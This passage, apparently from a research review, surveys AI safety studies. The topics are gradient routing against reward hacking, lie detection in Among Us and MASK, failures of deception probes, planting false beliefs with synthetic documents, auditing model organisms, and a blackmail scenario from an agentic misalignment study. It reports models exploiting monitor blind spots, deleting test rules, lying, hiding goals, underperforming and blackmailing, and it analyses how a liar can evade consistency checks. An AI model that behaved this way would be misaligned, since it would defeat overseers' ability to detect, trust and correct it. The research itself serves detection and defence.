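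The methods were less reliable when they had to estimate regret from experience. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent must collect keys to open chests but earns reward only for the chests. One regret-based method, ACCEL, did worse there than ordinary training because agents rarely got high scores by chance on the levels that mattered, so it underestimated the best possible score. When the researchers calculated that score exactly, ACCEL succeeded in all three mazes even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was link-breaking, the smallest nonzero share they tried. An algorithm can calculate the best possible score for a small maze, but no such calculation exists for most real tasks.

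The proof also assumes that developers can create levels that break the link, and that the reward is correct on those levels. If every available level has the cheese in the corner, choosing among them can't help. ACCEL could still succeed in that case when the researchers let it make edits that moved the cheese. A developer who doesn't know which features go together may not know what edits to allow.

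### From a 5 × 5 grid to language models

Researchers have tried gradient routing in both a gridworld and language models, which is unusual for a safety method. Training normally uses each example to adjust the whole network. Gradient routing restricts the adjustments from chosen examples to one part of the network, which developers can later remove or switch off. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

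One gridworld has 25 squares, two of which are marked Diamond and Ghost. The agent should go to Diamond, but the trainer can check only some of the squares it reaches, and the agent can see which ones. In the obvious approach, the agent loses a point if it is caught reaching Ghost and gains one for reaching any other marked square. Agents trained this way avoided Ghost when the trainer could check and went to it when it was nearby and the trainer couldn't check.

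Gradient routing gives the network two modules, one for Diamond and one for Ghost. When the trainer sees the agent reach either one, only the matching module learns from that attempt. When the trainer can't see the outcome, the whole network learns. After training, the agent used only the Diamond module. With checks on 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained with the other methods did with six times as many.

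Cloud and colleagues suggest that the labelled examples make each module slightly better at its own job, so it also handles more of the unlabelled cases and learns from them. They call this absorption. Absorption would explain why a few labels can affect unlabelled behaviour.

They found similar signs in language models. In a small model trained on children's stories, they tried to confine what it learned from stories about forests and trees to neurons that they would later delete. When only some of those stories were labelled, this removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training. When all of them were labelled, leaving them out made the knowledge harder to relearn than deleting the neurons did. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they confined learning from 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons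 at first damaged prediction of general text even more than prediction of virology text. After some retraining on both kinds of text, the prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on virology but only 0.032 higher on general text. Almost all of the virology increase remained when they left the 20 words out of the calculation.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. At the same general ability, their model knew less biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because the other articles also contain some biology. It needed 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of text, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the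 approach to models that already have hazardous knowledge, by moving that knowledge into removable parts.

The closest match to the gridworld is a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return both a solution and the test that checked it, and it earned reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number be used only once, or by changing the puzzle. A monitor could detect only the first method. A separate test, hidden from the model, measured whether it had really solved the puzzle.

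When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped returning fake tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. Like the gridworld agent, it had learned to misbehave where nobody could check. With gradient routing, the detected attempts changed only a removable part of the network. Removing that part cut all kinds of cheating almost to zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Without the monitor's labels, removing the same part left cheating at about 22%.

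The basic result therefore carried over from the grid to a language model. In both, penalising detected misbehaviour taught the agent to exploit the gaps in detection, while routing reduced the problem. But the language model needed extra training. Cloud and colleagues had warned that a network might not behave coherently after part of it was removed, so Ward and colleagues also trained the remaining part alone on a different coding task. In six simpler tests with a much smaller model, they let the monitor penalise cheating during that extra training, so those tests don't show what routing can do without a penalty.

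The size of the benefit can't be compared across these studies because the gridworld study measured average reward, the knowledge studies measured errors in predicting text, and Ward and colleagues measured how often the model cheated. The gaps in detection also differed. In the grid, every square was equally likely to be checked, whatever it contained, but the monitor for Qwen3-8B missed whole types of cheating. Labels matter in both settings. A forum post, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, reports that a version without labelled examples suppressed only about 63% of cheating, while versions with labels suppressed nearly all.

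None of these experiments varied logical density. In the grid, going to Diamond implies nothing about going to Ghost, whereas general biology implies a good deal about dangerous biology. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. The grid can't show how severe that problem is, because its two behaviours share little beyond the ability to move.

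### Exact rules and hand-picked hazards

The strongest argument for gridworlds is that they make causes easy to find. A researcher can move one box or change one term in a penalty, then run the test again. Langosco and colleagues used a 20 × 20 grid to check their definition of goal misgeneralization by calculating whether a path more likely came from an agent with a goal or from a fixed set of reactions. They found a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong place had a goal, and about 7% for one that had lost its way. But they wrote these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

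An exact hidden score is also valuable, but it doesn't require a tiny grid. SafeLife's designers can rerun a level without the agent, and Ward and colleagues could check every arithmetic answer. Social deduction games, in which players lie about hidden roles, offer a similar advantage for testing lie detectors.

Exact rules can also give a method help that it won't have elsewhere. AUP passed all five tests only with a perfect model of the grid, and ACCEL did best when an algorithm could solve the maze. Such results are useful for showing what a method could do with ideal information, but they may be a poor guide to how it would do without it.

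Gridworlds also contain few objects and usually one hazard each, which a researcher has picked by hand. Leike and colleagues wrote a separate hidden score for each environment, and they warn that an agent tuned to those scores wouldn't represent progress. They also note that such tests can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, and argue that a method that fails in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in the real world. That seems reasonable for whole methods, but less so for a method's particular settings, since AUP with a single auxiliary goal worked better in SafeLife than the small grids had suggested.

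Language models add another difficulty because they may have read about these environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of the grids but gives the models only a description of what they can see, what they are and which moves they can make. It leaves out the goals and safety rules so that models have to explore instead of repeating an answer they remember. A model may still recognise a well-known layout.

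*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) pairs five of the grids with five written scenarios, such as a database migration and a software deployment, that contain the same hazards. It also changes some of the original scoring. In one grid, Leike and colleagues gave the agent 5 points for drinking whisky that made most of its later moves random, and counted those points in the hidden score too. The new version calls the whisky an "item" and removes the 5 points from the hidden score, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The pairs could help show whether an agent that avoids a hazard in a grid also avoids it in a work task. But a database migration involves more objects than a grid, and a language model has probably read many warnings about it, so either factor could cause a difference in scores.

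## Are lies easier to detect in a closed world?

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead someone. A tester who knows every fact in a test world can tell which of a model's statements are false. But a false statement may be an honest mistake, so the tester also needs evidence of what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

Researchers often relax this definition. Some ignore intent and count any statement that contradicts the model's beliefs as a lie. Others look for deception, which doesn't require a false statement. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) counts a true statement as deceptive if the speaker uses it to mislead others and gain an advantage, for example by changing the subject.

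### A game with a complete record

In the video game Among Us, most players are crewmates, who do tasks around a map. A few are secretly impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without getting caught. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play a text version with five crewmates and two impostors. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone talks for three rounds, then votes on whom to eject. The models received the rules but no advice on how to deceive.

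The software tracks every player's role, location and actions, and what they have seen. Suppose an impostor kills a crewmate in one room, then claims to have been in another. The log shows that the claim is false. It also shows that the impostor's prompt listed its recent actions, which is good evidence that the impostor knew the claim was false. Intent is harder to establish, but the rules give impostors a clear reason to mislead. A crewmate who misreads the map and names the wrong room has no such reason.

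Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had GPT-4o-mini rate each player's output for lying and deception from 1 to 10. They turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels, which looked right when they checked them by hand. The labels therefore depend on the model's judgment rather than the game log, which could have provided exact labels for many statements about places and actions.

They then trained probes on Phi-4, using simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. One probe learned from contrasting honest and dishonest examples that included no games. On the games, its AUROC was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

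These scores may overstate what the probe can do. The deception labels closely matched the players' roles, so a probe that only recognised impostors would also score well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility. Their probes also failed on TruthfulQA, a set of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. They suggest that a model processing an incorrect answer isn't necessarily trying to be dishonest, so there may be no deception for the probes to detect.

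A complete record helps less when players avoid plain falsehoods. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models playing Among Us mostly equivocate rather than lie outright, and vague answers are hard to check against a log. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the game into a 3D world where players can also deceive through their behaviour. For example, an impostor may mislead others by silently pretending to do a task.

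### Ten follow-up questions

A tester who doesn't know the truth can still look for contradictions. Suppose there are 100 possible follow-up questions, and a lie contradicts the truthful answers to m of them. The liar answers them all truthfully. If the tester picks ten questions at random, and may pick the same one more than once, the probability of finding at least one contradiction is

1 − (1 − m/100)¹⁰

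This is 18% if m is 2 and 89% if m is 20. In a logically denser world, more facts usually bear on any one lie, so m should be larger and the lie easier to expose.

One objection is that a capable liar will adjust its other answers to fit the lie. The table shows how the probability of exposure depends on the share of answers the liar adjusts, out of those that would have contradicted the lie.

| Answers the lie contradicts | None adjusted | 90% adjusted | 99% adjusted |
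|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 89% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% |

A liar that adjusts 90% of the affected answers when m is 20 is as likely to be caught as one that adjusts none when m is 2. To keep the risk of being caught below 5%, a liar must adjust about 74% of the affected answers when m is 2, but about 97% when m is 20. A denser world therefore leaves less room for mistakes, though a capable liar can still avoid detection.

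Adjusting an answer also means telling another lie, which may need further lies to support it. Suppose Camila denies that Wyatt is her child. In the version of the small family that names Wyatt's mother, she must also deny that fact, and either her marriage to Xavier or that he is Wyatt's father. To stay consistent, a liar must deny a cut, which is a set containing at least one fact from every path that leads to the denied fact. The size of the smallest cut is the minimum number of extra denials. If every path ran through the marriage, denying the marriage would be enough, however many questions the original lie affected.

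Extra denials are risky for a liar in a closed world because the tester can check each one against the record. But a tester with a complete record could have checked the original lie too. Questioning is most useful when the tester knows some of the surrounding facts but not the disputed one, such as when a marriage register exists but a birth certificate doesn't.

A liar can also avoid contradiction by claiming not to remember. In Among Us, a tester could challenge a false claim of ignorance because the log records what each player saw, but most real settings have no such log.

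Honest speakers contradict themselves too. If an honest model gets 2% of follow-up questions wrong by accident, and each mistake contradicts its original statement, ten questions will make it look like a liar 18% of the time. Ten questions expose a real liar at the same rate when m is 2, so in a very sparse world the test may not distinguish a liar from an honest model.

To keep a lie consistent, a language model has to work out what the lie implies. If it does this in writing, a monitor might see it building the cover story. But adjusting a story may be getting easier as models get better at making inferences without writing them down. None of the lie-detection studies described here measured how much effort this adjustment takes.

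Some forms of questioning don't depend on contradictions. The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) asks a fixed set of questions unrelated to the suspected lie, then feeds the yes-or-no answers to a simple classifier. The classifier learned from examples of GPT-3.5 lying about factual questions, but it also worked on other models and on lies in a sales setting. Since the questions have no logical connection to the lie, a denser world wouldn't obviously improve this detector.

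### Answers with and without pressure

A tester can label a lie without knowing the truth if they have good evidence of what the model believes. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 examples in which a model has a reason to say something false, such as a role that requires it to defend an organisation. They also asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no facts, they added two related questions to check that the belief was consistent.

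MASK counts an answer as a lie if the model gives it under pressure and it contradicts the model's neutral answers. If the neutral answers disagree with one another, MASK treats the model as having no belief, and therefore as unable to lie. A model that wrongly believes the US poverty rate is 9%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. The true figure affects only a separate accuracy score.

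MASK relies on scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, rather than testing intent in each case. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been truthful, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

The original paper's lying rates, which ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2 among the ten models listed, are now out of date. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Anthropic's models, gives honesty rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%, but Code World Model scored only about 45%. That report counts only examples where a belief could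 be identified, while the original honesty score counts evasive answers as not lying, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Comparing answers can also detect lies well. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) gave a detector the five neutral answers and the statement made under pressure, without telling it which belief they implied. For a small model, Gemma 2 2B, the detector achieved an AUROC between 0.946 and 0.993 on three parts of MASK. Telling it the belief improved the best result by at most 0.006.

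This is close to the easiest case in the calculation above. Every neutral question bears directly on the lie, and the model has little reason to adjust its answers because the neutral conversations don't include the pressure. A model with a lasting reason to lie might give the same false answer with and without the pressure, and MASK would record it as an honest mistake.

### Probes trained on simple statements

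Probes could in principle catch a liar whose story is perfectly consistent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple factual statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on more realistic deception, including a scenario where a trading assistant hides its use of inside information. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

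Liars' Bench (2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie, including lies caused by a prompt and lies learned through fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that this style of probe and the unrelated-questions detector both performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Their own experiments show more clearly where detectors fail. They first prompted 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under neutral instructions. All four detectors they tried did better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. The table compares median results for these models and for prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

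| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on simple statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75). Part of the fall in accuracy therefore came from thresholds that didn't suit the new setting. A fourth detector, another language model that reads the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured that detector.

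Training may not have caused the whole drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender, the probe trained on simple statements and the unrelated-questions detector already performed near chance. These two detectors seem to work poorly on this type of lie. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training is a more likely cause of its drop.

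von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, kept the facts the same and changed the context. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and answer questions on which the character would be wrong. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

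In the first test, the honest answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. Another test separated truth from obedience. For example, the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

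| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
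| New probe: simple statements, plus answers to prompts that demand falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means the probe consistently mistakes the true answers for the lies. Most of the earlier probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in their training data. The new probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its success with the characters is better evidence. But other misleading cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe had nearly perfect scores on all three tests for such cues, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

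The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt is relevant to closed worlds because each of its prompts contains the facts needed to label the reply. It was among the most stable probes when the characters' prompts stayed the same. But its stability could also be explained by its training set, which was the largest at 129,776 replies, or by its honest and dishonest examples sharing the same prompts.

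Among Us, MASK and the trivia questions differ in the models used, the reasons for lying, the length of the conversations and how researchers labelled the lies. Some experiments hold some of these factors fixed, but none of the studies varies logical density, meaning how many other facts bear on a lie. The high scores in Among Us and the low scores on hidden behaviours therefore aren't evidence that lies are easier to detect in closed or dense worlds than in sparse ones.

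### Are the examples really lies?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum playing dead is probably just reacting to a threat.

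It's often unclear whether a model is being deliberately deceptive. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit that happened to do so.

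Role-play makes lies harder to label. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which it snapped to attention, adrenaline running through its veins. MASK would label the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model may have been writing fiction, as a novelist writes false sentences without lying.

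A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying so under questioning unless they presented strong evidence to the contrary or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. They think Gemini probably believed the claim. If so, a tester who compared its answers with and without the prompt would label a sincere mistake as a lie. Questioning can help establish what a model believes, but Smith and colleagues point out that it may fail when the model is keeping up a lie.

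A closed game only partly addresses this argument. The log in Among Us records actions as well as words, and Smith and colleagues consider actions that contradict a speaker's claims the most convincing evidence of deception. But an impostor has to deceive to win, so it may just be playing the role the rules assign.

One possible reply is to find beliefs that affect more than what a model says about them. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was female, or male, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. On new tasks where gender mattered, models built on one base model acted on the belief 60% of the time, and those built on a newer one did so 78% of the time. This is consistency questioning in practice, since the model denied the belief but didn't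 adjust its other answers to match the denial. The method only works for beliefs with such consequences, so it should be harder to use in a sparse world.

Researchers can also use a model's written reasoning to judge whether it is lying, as Cooney and colleagues did for most of their examples. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models, but warn that it labels any deception missing from the written reasoning as honest. A detector that passes a test labelled this way might recognise only lies that the model has planned in writing.

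Other researchers look for statements the model believes are false instead of trying to detect intent. Smith and colleagues agree that examples of such statements are easier to produce, but the examples still require evidence of what the model believes. Detectors built this way would also miss impostors who equivocate. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic deception, but they don't claim that the detectors will fail.

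### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on easily labelled falsehoods can detect ones that are harder to label. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts. The falsehoods usually contradict something established earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. For example, the model gives a wrong answer, then says "yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Labelling this exchange requires no special knowledge of the model, so each transcript is rather like a small closed world.

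Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript alone. For example, two models might both deny wanting to promote a certain company when only one of them has that goal. They used seven of Cooney and colleagues' trained models and added an eighth. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately underperformed at maths.

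The new probes did much better than Cooney and colleagues' probes. They had more varied training data, and the most powerful type could combine information from several layers and many words. Probes trained on the same data also did well at detecting hidden tasks pursued by AI agents and false answers from Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects. Closed transcripts can therefore be useful for training even when the lies to be detected depend on facts outside them.

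But the probes may not have been necessary for detecting lies about hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most powerful probe. They kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, which may have excluded the hardest cases.

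The low score for the model that underperformed at maths could mean the probe missed its lies, or the model didn't believe it was lying. When Hollinsworth and colleagues included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They think the model may not have been aware of its goal until it saw the example. The eighth model raises the same difficulty. It learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but behave normally with users of the free version. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the model may sincerely believe it has no such goal when it talks to free users, in which case those denials aren't lies.

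## Do planted facts and staged scenarios give the same results as real ones?

Researchers often have to plant the belief they want to study, as Cooney and colleagues did when they trained models to believe the user was female. A planted fact may contradict many other things the model knows, and the training that plants it may change the model in ways that ordinary learning wouldn't. Staged scenarios raise a similar problem, because researchers build them to see whether a model will do one particular thing and leave out most of the irrelevant details and harmless alternatives that a real workplace would have.

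### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assume the same false fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 false facts, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has four steps:

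1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the fact is true, including reasons for it and consequences of it.
2. Have a language model think of many kinds of document that might mention the fact, then write and revise 40,000 of them.
3. Put a short marker in front of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model is less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.
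4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.

The researchers compared this with two other methods, prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions a model reads before a conversation), and the researchers used the best one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights linking a subject to an answer.

The researchers measured "belief depth", which is how closely a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. A deep belief should affect related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should survive pressure, such as a debate with another model or a warning that the model has just been trained on something false. The model's internal activity should also represent the planted fact the same way it represents true statements, which they checked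 with probes.

Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout, often planting one consequence of a fact without the others. Prompted models used most of the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Only the synthetic documents produced beliefs that usually survived pressure, though this varied by fact.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Belief under pressure | Could a strict probe tell it from true facts? |
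|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually survived | No |
| Earlier event | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Usually survived | For 2 of 5 facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Yes |

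The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

The strict probe looked for any consistent difference between true statements and planted falsehoods, using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have detected that instead.

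### When the rest of the model's knowledge disagrees

Planted facts seem fragile when they contradict many connected facts the model has learned. An inverse cube law of gravity, for example, conflicts with what it has learned about orbits, tides and the length of the year. Planting that law may change the model's answers about gravity but, as in superficial unlearning, leave it many ways to infer the true law from other facts. Few other facts bear on whether Indonesia withdrew an application, so a planted claim about that would contradict little else the model has learned.

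Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts by plausibility, though, and didn't count the connections. The correct law of gravity probably appears far more often in pretraining text than the result of the Kansas vote, and repetition alone can make a fact harder to remove. The best predictor of success they reported was the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. That probability could reflect repetition, connections or both.

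The variety of the documents also mattered. The researchers generated 40,000 documents each time but changed the number of different prompts they used. More variety barely affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on related tasks. One explanation is that varied documents describe more of the false fact's consequences, which then support the fact. But varied documents also differ more in wording, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

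Other results count against a simple version of the density explanation, because they show that contradictory knowledge doesn't automatically correct a planted belief. When the researchers pointed out that a planted fact contradicted something else the model knew, the model usually defended the planted fact. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3 32B switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

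Fictional search results that gave the true account weakened the belief much more. But fictional results supporting the false account had a similar effect on the original model, so this may only show that models treat search results as true.

### A belief that passes the tests but doesn't guide later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a planted belief also affects what a model learns afterwards. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. The model then expressed this view in related tasks, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably.

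They next used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned more broadly and, for example, frame a colleague in a staged scenario. A prompt during training that says cheating is acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment. If the planted belief worked like the prompt, it should have prevented the misalignment too.

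The models with the planted belief ended up more misaligned. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that learned to cheat without the belief or a protective prompt. The synthetic documents had already increased misalignment on one test before the reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

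In another experiment, Jose and Stastny planted a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views. After learning to cheat, the models did adopt those views. They conclude that synthetic documents can add an association more reliably than they can override one. This fits the idea that planted beliefs are less likely to take hold when they conflict with background knowledge, although the link between cheating and misalignment is a learned association, not a logical implication. The two experiments also planted different beliefs, so the difference in results may not be due only to whether the association was new.

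A planted belief can therefore pass every test of depth that researchers apply and still behave differently from a real one during later training. A safety method that works on a model with a planted belief might fail on a model that acquired the same belief in another way.

### Planting a fact through the prompt

Training a separate model for every false fact is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model on documents about many facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They could then put a new fact in the tag and test whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

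An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3 8B succeeded 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On some harder tests, the method did nearly as well as training a model on documents about the one fact being tested. It did less well when a user challenged the answer, and most egregious facts remained hard to plant, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

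The researchers also searched the trained model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong", using the Jacobian lens, the same tool DUMIC uses to find names. These words appeared much less often than when the original model read the same false facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't just repeating a statement it had internally marked as false.

In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. Its scores rose on several tests, but they warn that it may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from. Training a model to pass a test of belief makes passing weaker evidence that the model believes the fact.

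### Training marks that make hidden facts easy to find

Models with planted beliefs are one type of "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a known, unusual property. Researchers use model organisms to test auditing methods, which are methods for discovering what a model has learned or is hiding. But an auditing method may succeed by detecting how the researchers trained the model rather than the property itself.

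Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong this effect can be. They gave ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning, then compared its internal activity on the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to baking. When they added this difference to the model's activity while it answered questions on other topics, the model wrote about baking.

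They then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what 33 model organisms had learned. Twenty had planted facts, and the other 13 had learned behaviours such as giving risky financial advice.

| What the agent could use | Identified the general subject | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activity differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
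| Ordinary conversation and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These figures would probably be much lower for a model that acquired a hidden goal during broad training. In a separate test, Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training left few or no such traces.

A uniform training set helps explain the traces. If every document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time. Suppose this saves one unit of error on each cake document but costs c units on any other document. If p is the share of documents about cakes, leaning towards cakes is worthwhile when

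p > c(1 − p)

With only cake documents, p is 1 and the lean always helps. If c were 10, the lean would stop helping once the set contained one ordinary page for every ten cake documents. An auditing method that detects a constant lean would then find less, even if the model still believed the false fact.

The real experiments showed a similar pattern. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably in the three small models tested. In Llama 3.2 1B, this mix reduced the traces to the level of the comparison data but also weakened the planted belief. With two web pages per synthetic document, one measure of the traces was close to its baseline in all three models, though some telltale words remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

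Mixing in other text doesn't remove every clue. Slocum and colleagues used equal amounts of synthetic and web text, but asking their models about any surprising beliefs still often revealed the planted fact. They attribute this to wording in the synthetic documents that expressed surprise. An auditor who tried this question on several such models could conclude that it was a good way to find hidden beliefs, when it worked mainly because of a habit of the model that wrote the documents.

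The training method matters as well as the data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) concludes that how easily researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly on how they trained it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training on preferences between answers instead of on example answers, then moving the weights part of the way back towards those of the original model. Its measures of realism correlated with auditing results, but it didn't show that greater realism caused the differences in those results. A model organism could also score well on those measures but be unrealistic in some other way.

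### A few emails that point to blackmail

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment placed models in fictional companies where a harmful act could help them reach a goal. In one scenario, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and could use this as blackmail. According to Anthropic's account, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses as survey material, models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to take harmful actions like this.

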